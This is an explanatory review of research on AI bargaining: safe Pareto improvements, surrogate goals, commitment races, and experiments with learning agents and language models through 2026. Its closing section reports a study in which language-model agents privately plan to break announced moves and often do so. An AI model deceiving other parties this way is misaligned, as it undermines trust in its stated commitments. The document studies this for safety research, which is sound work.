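The same is true of the agents in the moral hazard example. Each locks in 60 without seeing whether the other takes part, but would have waited if it had known that there would be no SPI.

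In the simultaneous setting, participation independence and the beliefs described above are enough for each agent to prefer the SPI. DiGiovanni says the precise argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some SPI researchers consider the condition important. One benefit of foreknowledge independence is protection against opponents that don't use SPIs. If Alice raises her demand from 50% to 60% because she expects an SPI, and then meets an opponent that demands 50% and refuses to use an SPI, they will have a conflict that her original demand would have avoided.

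Foreknowledge independence may be especially hard to achieve if people make many of the relevant decisions long before bargaining starts. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's worry that someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI in 20 years might make many decisions differently in the meantime, possibly including how to train the AI, because they expect surrogate goals to protect them.

### Kovařík's caravan

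AI researcher Vojtěch Kovařík developed this worry in *Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals* (2021). He argues that SPIs work fully as intended only if everyone otherwise behaves as if SPIs didn't exist. He imagines a "Surrogate Fairy" who arrives after the parties have sent out their representatives and offers them a contract nobody had expected.

In his main example, bandits ambush a merchant's caravan and demand some of its goods. Under the SPI, the bandits make their demand unarmed, and the caravan responds as it would have to an armed demand. The merchant's payoff comes first in each cell.

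| | Bandits refuse the SPI | Bandits accept the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant orders the caravan to give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Merchant orders the caravan to resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits do one point better by accepting the SPI, whatever the merchant orders. But once they accept, the merchant does better by ordering the caravan to resist, getting 9 instead of 4. The bandits then get −1, instead of the 3 they would have got if nobody had thought of the SPI. If the bandits can commit first and let the merchant see their commitment, they will refuse the SPI, because the caravan then does better to give in.

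Few people would object if this made bandits quit, so Kovařík also considers rangers who charge the merchant for keeping the forest free of monsters. If the merchant stops paying them, they leave, and the route becomes too dangerous to use. The merchant ends up with 0 and the rangers with 1, although each would have got 3 without the SPI.

The merchant doesn't have to plan this, because once SPIs are common, merchants who happen to send tougher caravans earn more, and others may copy them or go out of business. Inspecting one caravan's orders wouldn't reveal that the merchant would have chosen a more timid crew without SPIs.

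Oesterheld replied that he already knew about this requirement and that people could sometimes meet it. For example, two parties could hire lawyers to bargain for them and pay the lawyers according to the SPI's modified payoffs. The lawyers would have a reason to ignore a client who begged them never to give in. He acknowledged that a client might still hire a more aggressive lawyer.

Another participant in the discussion proposed that the caravan work out what it would do if all demands were armed, and commit to doing the same when the bandits come unarmed. Kovařík agreed that this would solve the problem but had no idea how anyone could make such a commitment, because a world without SPIs might differ in so many other ways. The proposal closely resembles foreknowledge independence, and DiGiovanni cites Kovařík's objection when introducing that idea.

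When DiGiovanni published his SPI agenda in 2026, Kovařík asked him to list scenarios where SPIs should help if most of the planned research succeeded. Kovařík had thought about SPIs a lot but had always prioritised other research because he couldn't find good enough ways to make progress on them. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios were important and asked for an example of what Kovařík had in mind.

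The agenda contains some scenarios, but the more realistic ones show how agents could lose the chance to use an SPI. In one, developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. A war between AI systems then wipes out humanity, and the AI can no longer get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult people. The doomsday-device example is closer to what Kovařík wanted, but it doesn't explain how real systems would come to have readable programs or trust each other's commitments.

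### Which conditions could a test check?

Some of the open questions need proofs and others need experiments. A few depend on how an agent ought to reason, which neither proofs nor experiments can settle.

| Question | Kind | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the theorem survive if one agent commits first? | Mathematical | A proof or a counterexample |
| Does a conditional fallback remove the incentive to hold out? | Mathematical | A proof for the revised program |
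| Do agents demand more when they expect an SPI? | Empirical | An experiment that varies what they expect |
| Do agents bargain harder against those who offer a fallback? | Empirical | An experiment that varies the offer |
| Can outsiders tell what a system would have demanded in other circumstances? | Empirical | Predictions that researchers check by running the system again |
| Should an agent treat its own choice as evidence about the other's? | Normative | Argument about decision theory |
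| Which alternatives must an SPI beat before an agent has good reason to use it? | Normative | Argument about rational choice |

The belief condition is partly empirical and partly normative. An experimenter can measure whether agents expect punishment from a known group of opponents and whether they receive it. But these measurements wouldn't establish what an agent should believe about an unfamiliar opponent in a dispute with much higher stakes.

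Foreknowledge independence is easier to test with AI systems than with people, because a researcher can run the same system many times from the same starting point. Before the system set its demand, the researcher would tell it in some runs that the other side would use an SPI, and in others that the other side would refuse. If the average demand was 60% in the first case and 50% in the second, the system would fail the test. To check participation independence, the researcher would keep the system's expectations the same and change only whether the other side actually took part.

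*Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a plan for finding cases where a model's behaviour or reasoning about SPIs is unambiguously bad. A model might, for example, make an irreversible commitment without considering less risky alternatives. Looking for such clear cases avoids having to decide which disputed theory of bargaining is correct. But the plan tests an already trained model, so it can't show whether the developers would have trained the model to be less aggressive if they hadn't expected an SPI to protect them.

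## Why could the claims not be tested before language-model agents?

The tests proposed so far need agents that can state a demand, understand a threat, make a binding commitment and check whether the other side has made one. No AI system could do all of this when Kokotajlo described commitment races in 2019, or when Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) in 2021. That was the main obstacle, but there were others that better AI systems would not have removed. The disasters that conflict researchers worry about would be rare, the theory often allows several outcomes, and its predictions depend on quantities that nobody had measured.

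### The missing agents

Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that the AI systems of the time were too limited in ability and scope to threaten humanity's survival. Their 29 research directions included "open-source" equilibria, which agents might reach if they could read each other's code.

Game-playing agents had some of the necessary abilities. By 2021, several groups had trained agents to play Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. But these agents played the "no-press" version, in which players can't send messages, so they couldn't threaten or promise anything in words. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues point out that earlier work on negotiation between learning agents had not used independently trained agents. Agents may cooperate just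 because they were trained together, but conflict researchers worry about systems from different developers.

Agents of this kind usually chose from a short list of moves. To let one make threats, its designers would have had to add a move called "threaten" and decide what it did. To give it a surrogate goal, they would have had to tell it that a rival's offer to burn its own money was a threat. But a test of surrogate goals should measure whether the agent recognises this without being told, and whether it responds as it would to an ordinary threat.

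Commitment was hard to test for a similar reason. A programmer could freeze an agent's policy, but then the programmer had made the commitment. In a commitment race, agents bind themselves early because they have worked out that doing so would benefit them, and an agent whose policy was frozen by a programmer had not done that reasoning.

### Rare disasters and too many equilibria

If one dispute in 1,000 between AI systems ended in catastrophe, researchers would have to watch about 3,000 disputes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe, and nobody would allow such an experiment. They could study harmless disputes instead, but would then need a reason to think that agents behave the same way when much more is at stake.

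Even with plenty of data, researchers often could not tell what the theory predicted. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, every outcome in the table can occur, so no single game can contradict it. A long series of games could, for example if drivers dared half the time instead of the predicted one time in six. But those drivers might be taking turns to dare, which would still fit the theory because it is an equilibrium of the repeated game.

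Folk theorems, a family of results about repeated games, imply that patient players can sustain many outcomes as equilibria. According to *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021), this variety is most striking in games with mixed motives. One example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3.

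If both players always cooperate, each averages −1. If the first always cooperates but the second defects every third round, the first averages (−1 − 1 − 3)/3 = −1.67 and the second averages (−1 − 1 + 0)/3 = −0.67. Both still do better than the −2 they would get from permanent defection, so patient players can sustain this arrangement too, if each would respond to any departure by defecting forever. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium. An experimenter could therefore describe equal cooperation, lopsided cooperation or no cooperation at all as equilibrium play.

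The argument for commitment races also lacked estimates of how likely AI systems were to lock in unseen and how long they would take to verify each other's commitments. The first estimate matters because, in the 60% game, an agent gains by locking in only if it thinks the other has less than a 20% chance of doing so unseen. Without these estimates, someone who believed in commitment races could reconcile almost any rate of clashes with the argument.

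### Should the theory assume equilibrium?

Assuming a Nash equilibrium narrows the predictions. In the 60% game, the agents would clash either never or 4% of the time, depending on the equilibrium. But DiGiovanni argued in 2026 that researchers should not make this assumption about AI bargaining. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) summarises his argument in its research list, calling the assumption confused and an obstacle to work on SPIs.

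To reach a Nash equilibrium deliberately, agents must predict each other correctly. But an agent may prefer not to look at what would help it predict the other, as Bob prefers not to look at Alice's program on the server. DiGiovanni's main objection is that the standard arguments for expecting equilibrium don't account for this incentive.

Theorems, including one that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published in 1993, support the view that rational agents will learn to predict each other from experience. DiGiovanni answers that experience is compatible with too many forecasts. Suppose Alice studies Bob's past disputes. They may have involved much lower stakes, or taken place where someone could enforce the rules. Bob has probably also changed his mind since then about how others reason. Alice could reasonably extrapolate from this record in several ways and reach different forecasts.

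Alice could instead ask what she would do in Bob's position, but DiGiovanni thinks this works only between agents that reason in very similar ways. He expects rational agents to fall into several such clusters. He quotes the economist David Pearce, who objected in 1984 that predicting others by introspection assumes there is only one rational choice to find. DiGiovanni also rejects the claim that equilibrium models have a good empirical record, since people often depart from their predictions even in simple games.

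He proposes treating each agent as making its own decision under uncertainty, and asking which beliefs about the others are plausible and why. This makes the rate of clashes harder to predict, since in the 60% game it could be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on what the agents believe. But it also suggests a better experiment, in which researchers ask each agent for its beliefs before it moves. An agent that only wants to maximise its expected payoff should lock in if it thinks the other has a 10% chance of locking in, and wait if it thinks the chance is 30%. If agents regularly did the opposite, the model would be wrong about them, whatever the overall rate of clashes.

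The argument is more convincing for a first encounter with very high stakes than for routine bargaining. Two trading systems that meet thousands of times a day have many chances to correct their mistakes about each other.

### Learning agents that punish defection

Machine-learning researchers could already build agents that learned by trial and error in simple games. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) used such agents to study whether punishment could sustain cooperation between systems that keep learning after deployment.

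Their method, learning tit-for-tat, is based on the strategy of cooperating with those who cooperate and defecting against those who defect. For a learning agent, cooperating means trying to learn the policy that maximizes the two players' total reward. It is hard for an agent to verify that the other is doing this, because it sees only the other's moves, and learners make some moves at random to explore. A selfish-looking move might therefore be exploration or an attempt to cheat.

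A learning tit-for-tat agent keeps two models of its opponent. The cooperative model is based on the assumption that the opponent is learning to maximise the total reward, while the other is fitted to whatever the opponent has done. After each episode of 20 moves, the agent compares how well the two models explain the recent moves. If the cooperative model does clearly worse, the agent tries to minimise the opponent's reward for one episode.

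Clifton and Riché tested these agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma above, with random noise in the rewards, and in the Coin Game, where a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The players do best overall if each collects only its own colour, but each also gains from taking the other's coins.

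The results were averages over ten runs. Two learning tit-for-tat agents reached the highest total payoff in both games. They also learned to cooperate with "exploiters", which simulated the test for cheating and defected only when they expected not to be caught. The agents punished a simple selfish learner effectively, but doing so left them with low payoffs.

Choosing how strict to make the test was a strategic decision. The table shows average payoffs over the first 4,000 moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the learning tit-for-tat agent's payoff first. The exploiter in the last column assumed it faced the lenient test.

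| Agent's test for cheating | Against an agent with the same test | Against the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| Lenient | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

The strict test penalized exploitation, but pairs of strict agents did worse together, presumably because they punished each other for innocent moves. Clifton and Riché calculated an equilibrium for owners choosing among these agents and others with intermediate settings. In it, one owner would get −1.23 on average and the other −1.08, slightly worse than full cooperation but much better than −2. Over longer runs, both agents in every pairing they tried reached about −1.

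In these experiments, learning agents enforced cooperation without reading each other's code. But the designers had already settled the questions that make bargaining difficult. Both agents aimed for the same measure of joint welfare, so once they cooperated they had nothing to disagree about. They also knew each other's rewards, which Clifton and Riché considered perhaps their most restrictive assumption, because neither agent could lie about what it wanted. Because punishment was part of the algorithm, the experiments couldn't show whether an agent would choose to commit to punishing.

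*Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier draft by Clifton and Riché, also considered an idealised case of "perfect policy monitoring". *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) studied two learners that played a simple game repeatedly, where each could use the other's decision-making to predict its next move. To stop them from predicting each other's predictions forever, Hutter required each agent to ignore its opponent with at least a small probability.

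Hutter's transparent agents reliably learned to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, each agent tried to push the other towards its own preferred equilibrium. They had much more trouble reaching an outcome that was good for both, and some learning methods could lead to the worst outcome for both. This supports DiGiovanni's view that transparency can solve collective action problems without solving bargaining problems. But the agents were transparent from the start, so they never had to decide whether to look at their opponent or let it look at them.

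### Agents with different standards of fairness

Stastny and colleagues dropped the assumption that both agents pursue the same measure of joint welfare. They imagined two companies that train negotiating systems separately, each with a reasonable idea of fairness, and deploy them without consulting each other. Their simplest game was an uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

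| | Second agent picks Bach | Second agent picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First agent picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A utilitarian, who wants the highest total payoff, would have both agents pick Bach, for a total of 5. An egalitarian, who cares most about whoever gets least, would have both pick Stravinsky. Someone who wants to maximise the product of the payoffs would toss a coin between the two concerts, for average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. All three standards treat the players impartially, but agents that follow different standards may go to different concerts.

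Stastny and colleagues compared this game and a more complex one with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, each of which has only one obvious way to cooperate. They used two kinds of learning agent, one of which was a version of tit-for-tat with an explicit standard of fairness. The other, called LOLA, had no such standard but took account of how its behaviour would affect what its opponent learned.

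In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated when they met. In the two bargaining games, agents from separate runs did slightly worse than agents trained together if their standards matched, and much worse if their standards differed. Separate runs of LOLA settled on different outcomes in Bach or Stravinsky, although nobody had given the agents different standards. When agents from those runs met, they often failed to coordinate.

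The more complex game was a new version of the Coin Game. The two players can pick up a "cooperation" coin only by moving onto it together, which benefits one of them more than the other. Each player can also pick up "disagreement" coins of its own colour without the other's help. Always taking the cooperation coins gives the highest combined payoff. Under a standard that penalises inequality, the less favoured player may also take some disagreement coins.

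Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of tit-for-tat agents on a scale where 0 is a breakdown of cooperation and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two standards. They also tested flexible agents that accepted both standards. If a flexible agent noticed its opponent following the other standard, it picked again at random between the two instead of punishing.

| Standard the first agent accepts | Second agent is utilitarian | Second agent dislikes inequality | Second agent accepts both |
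|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Dislikes inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A mismatch between the players' standards did severe harm in one direction, with a score of 0.12, and almost none in the other, at 0.92. The rules of the game suggest a reason. If the less favoured player thinks it deserves extra coins and its utilitarian partner disagrees, the partner treats taking them as cheating and punishes it. With the standards swapped, the favoured player would tolerate its partner taking extra coins, but the partner never tries to. Whether two standards clash can therefore depend on which player holds which, so a test of only one arrangement could have missed the problem.

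Flexibility raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. But a flexible agent avoids a breakdown with a stubborn one by following the stubborn agent's standard, so an owner who foresees this has a reason to deploy a stubborn agent.

Stastny and colleagues also explain why insisting on one's own standard works badly against someone who does the same. In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose the first agent follows a utilitarian equilibrium and the second an egalitarian one. The first agent can get at most 2 per round, its payoff in the egalitarian equilibrium, because that would not be an equilibrium if the agent could gain by departing from it. For the same reason, the second agent can get at most 1, its payoff in the utilitarian equilibrium. If both agents always pick their own preferred concert, they get nothing.

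This is a small working example of Kokotajlo's two AIs with incompatible definitions of bullying. It also supports the claim that agents can cooperate well within their own training run and still fail with strangers. But it doesn't test whether agents would race to commit, because the researchers fixed the standards before the agents met. Each agent knew the other's rewards, and those that could change standards followed a rule the programmers had written. The agents couldn't discuss which standard to use. Stastny and colleagues suggested training future agents to deliberate together about such standards.

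### People as stand-ins

People can understand threats made in words and argue about fairness, and a computer can enforce their commitments in an experiment. *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek, 2013) combined laboratory experiments with research on East Asian wars to test Fearon's explanations of why rational states fight. Experiments were useful because real wars have many causes at once, which makes it hard to isolate any one.

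*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) examined private information and the inability to commit. A country that is about to become stronger may be unable to promise that it won't use its strength later, which gives its rival a reason to attack first. Conflict was much more frequent when subjects faced this problem. Private information did not significantly affect the amount of conflict when power was about to shift.

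Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied a similar situation. When fighting was very costly, their subjects almost never started a preventive war if the rising power had made a large enough offer at the start. The size of that offer mattered even though the rising power could demand more later.

Both experiments provide evidence about a mechanism that AI conflict research borrows from political science, but we can learn little from them about commitment races, which have the opposite cause. Quek's subjects fought more when they couldn't commit to peace, whereas agents in a commitment race clash because each can commit to a demand. Better commitment devices might therefore reduce the first kind of conflict and increase the second.

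People are also poor substitutes for AI systems in some respects. A subject can't rewrite their own goals, make a copy of themselves or let an opponent read their reasoning. Experimenters can pay subjects as if they had a surrogate goal, but the subjects will still know what they really care about. The payments are also small, although this matters less when a theory depends only on the relative sizes of the payoffs.

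Researchers could also have had people bargain with machines, as Clifton proposed in 2020. There was still little evidence on this in 2026, when Fu, Hanaki and Wang ran a laboratory experiment using a bargaining game with three rounds of alternating offers (*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*).

### Evidence from history

Clifton notes that political scientists have long modelled arms races as a Prisoner's Dilemma and international crises as Chicken. The Cold War involved real threats and very high stakes, but it happened only once. Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war is 1% under one theory and 0.1% under another. The probability of 40 years without nuclear war is then 67% under the first theory and 96% under the second, so such a period favours the second by a factor of only about 1.4, even though the risk estimates differ by a factor of ten.

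Clifton also asks whether transparency makes dangerous commitments more or less likely. A country that watches its rival closely will probably notice if the rival starts to build a doomsday device, and may be able to respond in time. But the device is useful as a threat only if others know about it, so being watched is also a reason to build one. Historical cases can show that both effects exist, but not which would be larger for AI systems that could verify each other's commitments within seconds.

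The record also lacks some of the most relevant cases, because societies restrict which commitments people can make. In Clifton's example, the law usually doesn't let someone who makes a threat arrange to be locked up if they don't carry it out. AI systems might be able to make such commitments freely, and there is little history of what happens when everyone can.

DiGiovanni mentions two possible precedents for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), single combat and counting coup, but warns that both differ from SPIs in important ways. In single combat, two champions fight in place of their armies. In counting coup, a practice among Native Americans of the Great Plains, a warrior won honour by touching an enemy in battle and getting away, without having to kill him.

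Single combat resembles the simulated war described earlier, but it is safe only under certain conditions. In the dispute over a territory worth 10, war was worth 4 to the first country. If its champion has the same 60% chance of winning as its army, single combat is worth 6. If its champion has only a 30% chance, single combat is worth 3, so the country would do better to fight the war. The losing side must also keep its word even though its army is still intact.

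Such customs show that enemies have sometimes found less destructive ways to settle a dispute or win prestige. But historians can't observe what the two sides would have demanded without the custom. If kings picked more quarrels because they expected a champion to do the fighting, single combat had the same moral hazard that Kovařík fears from SPIs.

### Where the main claims stood in 2021

In the table, "untested" means that an experiment was feasible but the question was still open, "not yet testable" means that the necessary AI systems didn't exist, and "untestable in principle" means that no observation could settle the claim.

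| Claim | Status around 2021 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that read each other's code can cooperate in equilibrium in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | Proved | Results on program games date from 2004 |
| Some changes to a game are sure to leave every player at least as well off | Proved, under assumptions | Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives avoid dominated actions and play equivalent games alike |
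| People who can bind themselves will rush to do so when verification is slow | Untested | A laboratory could run the 60% game |
| People demand more if they expect an SPI to soften any clash | Untested | A laboratory could vary what they expect |
| AI systems that can modify themselves will get into commitment races | Not yet testable | No system could decide to bind itself and prove that it had |
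| An AI system with a surrogate goal will respond to surrogate threats as it would to default threats | Not yet testable | No available agent understood threats in words well enough |
| Advanced AI systems will choose to use SPIs | Not yet testable | The systems didn't exist, and the theory of their incentives was incomplete |
| Distant agents will return the favour in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) | Untestable in principle | The agents in Treutlein's model are causally disconnected |
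| An agent ought to follow evidential rather than causal decision theory | Untestable in principle | The claim is about how one ought to choose |

The proofs showed that a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) was better than the default, but not when an agent would choose to use one. DiGiovanni and colleagues didn't publish their conditions for that until 2024, so in 2021 researchers would have been unsure which beliefs to measure, even with a perfect test subject.

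### Checks that could have come earlier

Researchers could have tested the two claims about people without language models. In the January 2020 agenda, Clifton asked how quickly people would commit if they had repeated chances to do so, and how others would react. Quek had been running laboratory war games since at least 2013, so the methods were available.

An experimenter could have had pairs of people play the 60% game for money, while a computer enforced their commitments and varied the verification delay. The experimenter could also have asked each player beforehand how likely the other was to lock in, which would have supplied the probability that Kokotajlo's argument leaves unspecified.

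A small change to the game would have tested for moral hazard. After a clash, the players in every pair would receive 20 each instead of nothing. The experimenter would tell half of the pairs about this before they chose and the other half only afterwards. If the pairs who knew in advance locked in more often, the difference would measure how much the softer outcome had encouraged them to do so. This is very close to the comparison that foreknowledge independence requires, and it would have directly tested Kovařík's objection in the year he raised it.

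Researchers could also have done more with simple learning agents, as Bell and colleagues did by studying them in Newcomb-like problems. For example, experiments could have let agents like Hutter's choose whether to look at their opponent before moving, or let agents like those of Stastny and colleagues choose when to commit to a standard of fairness.

One could reasonably doubt that such studies were worth the effort, because students playing for small sums, or networks with a handful of moves, may be a poor guide to systems that can rewrite themselves. If people had not rushed to commit, a believer in commitment races could have cited Kokotajlo's earlier point that people are bad at making binding commitments. But the experimenter's computer would have removed that difference by enforcing the commitments. The basic argument also covers any agent that chooses by expected consequences, so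 a clear failure of its prediction in the laboratory would have needed an explanation.

CLR later turned to empirical work, and a note attached to Clifton's agenda refers readers to a "measurement agenda" for CLR's plans as of June 2024. By then, researchers could describe a threat to a language model in ordinary English and read its reply. Testing the claims about surrogate goals required this ability. Paying a person to dislike burned money shows how people respond to incentives, but not whether developers can give an AI system a new concern and have it treat threats against that concern like any others.

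## What have tests with language models shown?

The first known experiment on surrogate goals appeared in April 2026, more than eight years after Baumann's blog post. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. They knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals or safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). The models they used were about two years old by then, and included versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from March 2024.

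### Threats to burn money

GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, who owns a restaurant, to pay for a listing in its business directory. In the default threat, ScamCo says it will spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant if he refuses. In the surrogate threat, it says it will burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener says it will do something nobody minds, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

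The model could either give in or refuse. The researchers sampled its answer 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial, because an agent that always refuses treats default and surrogate threats alike. Other models gave in too easily, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as much as to default ones. The researchers suggest this is because, in the text these models learned from, someone who makes an odd threat usually has a reason to think it will work. An agent like this would be easy to exploit, since anyone could invent something to threaten.

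The researchers therefore added instructions that made the responses more varied and told the models not to give in to pointless threats, so the "default" behaviour came partly from the prompt. The experiment could still show whether a model treats two kinds of threat alike, but it provides little evidence of how models respond to threats without such instructions.

### Four ways to give a model a surrogate goal

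The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals, told the model to adopt one, and gave examples of how to tell surrogate threats from other situations.

The second method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. In one version, the researchers recorded how GPT-3.5 responded to default threats, then trained it to give the same responses to the matching surrogate threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and kept 32 for testing.

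The third method used a short program that called the model up to three times, starting a fresh conversation each time:

1. **Detect.** The model decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. **Translate.** If it does, the model rewrites it as the matching default threat. ScamCo's threat to burn money becomes a threat to spread rumours.
3. **Respond.** The model decides whether to give in to the rewritten threat. If it found no surrogate threat in the first step, it responds to the original scenario.

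The text given to the model in the last step doesn't mention surrogate goals or burned money. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model must give in to surrogate threats exactly as often as to default threats, because the text is the same in both cases. A model that did all three steps in one conversation might refuse more often, since the earlier steps would show that nobody would really be hurt.

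The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the translation.

### Matching responses and side effects

The researchers scored each method by comparing how often the model gave in to a surrogate threat with how often the original model gave in to the default threat. They squared the difference for each scenario and averaged the results. They also corrected for chance, because even if a model had a 50% chance of giving in to each threat, two sets of 20 samples would typically differ by about 16 percentage points.

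Fine-tuning matched the default responses best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt much worse. Unlike the simple prompt, fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to default threats almost unchanged. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so the three-step method produced usable results with that model for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal should affect only how an agent responds to threats. An agent that really hated burning money might waste its owner's resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. To check for this, the researchers created 1,216 scenarios in which the agent could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as one in which a bush fire "threatened" a house full of cash. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the models' choices.

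| Method | Change in non-threat scenarios |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall. If it detects no surrogate threat, the model receives the original question unchanged. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores did not fall.

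In 2021, nobody could test whether an AI system with a surrogate goal would respond to surrogate threats as it would to default threats. The experiment shows that some models can respond this way fairly accurately in short written scenarios with two possible answers.

But even a small mismatch could matter. In the earlier example of hostile advertisements, the rival expects $44 from either threat if the company's agent gives in 90% of the time. If the agent gives in to the surrogate threat only 87% of the time, the rival expects 0.87 × 60 − 0.13 × 100 = $39.20 from it, and would do better to threaten the advertisements.

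DiGiovanni's agenda allows for this by making surrogate threats cheaper to carry out. He calls a target's policy α-concession-equivalent if the target concedes as often to a surrogate threat as to an original threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to execute. If α is 1.1, threatening to burn $91 works as well as threatening to spend $100 on advertisements. The threatener then has a reason to choose the surrogate threat, and a larger α could offset some doubt about whether the target's surrogate goal is real. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the case where α is 1, which they considered harder to implement.

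### What happens when the threatener can choose?

The scenarios fixed every threat in advance, with no threatener taking part, so the experiment didn't test whether ScamCo would switch from rumours to burning money, or whether it would believe that David's agent cared about burned money. The claim that a surrogate goal deflects threats is still untested. A next experiment could have a second model play ScamCo, let it inspect David's agent, and record which threat it makes.

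The experiment also didn't test Kovařík's objection. In its setup, knowing that surrogate threats were harmless couldn't make David's agent more stubborn, and David couldn't choose a tougher agent.

Oesterheld and colleagues note that real threats are harder to translate into surrogate threats. A company could respond to a rival's hostile advertisements with a positive campaign of its own, but the matching response to a rival's threat to burn money is unclear. A default threat might also involve a third party that the surrogate threat doesn't affect. For such cases, they suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, instead of comparing individual responses.

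### Looking for behaviour that rules out SPIs

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is also testing whether models would close off the chance to use an SPI. DiGiovanni's agenda lists the failures that CLR's evaluations should look for:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Incompatible commitment | Makes or recommends a commitment that could rule out an SPI, perhaps because a user asked for it |
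| Missed opportunity | Fails to suggest or use an SPI where one is clearly advisable |
| Misunderstanding | Reads a definition of SPIs and still gives wrong answers about what counts as one |
| Bad reasoning | Rejects an SPI because it is confused about the other side's incentives |
| Overconfidence | Treats a question that experts dispute as settled |
| Failure to investigate | Makes a high-stakes commitment without looking for relevant information, despite having the time and tools to do so |

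An agent can have good reasons to refuse to use an SPI, so a refusal isn't always a failure. DiGiovanni plans to test models first in ordinary chats, then in negotiations where they delegate to other agents, and finally in complex simulated worlds. He also wants to see whether models do better after reading material about SPIs.

There are few results so far. In its summer update, the Center on Long-Term Risk says it has posted a brief report on whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, and that it is building a benchmark of how well models understand SPIs. The Center gives no failure rates in the update and says very limited staff capacity is holding the work back. In his guide to the evaluations, DiGiovanni offers collaborators access to a private code repository.

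DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. But he thinks they may clearly fail on only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts.

These evaluations provide only indirect evidence about whether advanced AI systems will use SPIs. A model that fails them might close off the option by mistake, but a model could also pass and still refuse an SPI because it expects to do better without one.

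### Announcements that don't bind

More evidence exists on whether models do what they say they will. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. They used GPT-5.2 (2025), Llama 4 Maverick (2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, and then chose its actual move. Making an announcement didn't reduce an agent's payoff or commit it to the move.

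In one of the games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each diner gets a payoff of 3 if everyone orders a cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders an expensive one. If only one diner orders the expensive meal, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8. Each diner always does better by ordering the expensive meal, so the game is a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game:

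| Model | A game where it rarely broke its word | A game where it often did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, when the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort | 96.7%, when splitting the restaurant bill |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, in the same effort game | 61.9%, when one player must pay a cost or everyone loses |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when overfishing can destroy a shared lake | 98.6%, when a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go |

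In the games where models most often acted against their announcements, they had already planned privately to do so in more than 90% of those cases. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it included an instruction to maximise their own outcome and separate questions about what they planned to do and what they would announce.

Breaking an announcement didn't always hurt anyone. When five Llama agents split the bill, they usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98.4% of their announcements but earned 2.99 each, almost the best result the group could get. Five GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they always ordered the expensive meal and earned 2 each.

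The bigger problem came when different models played together. The table shows what one Llama agent earned in a group with four agents of another type.

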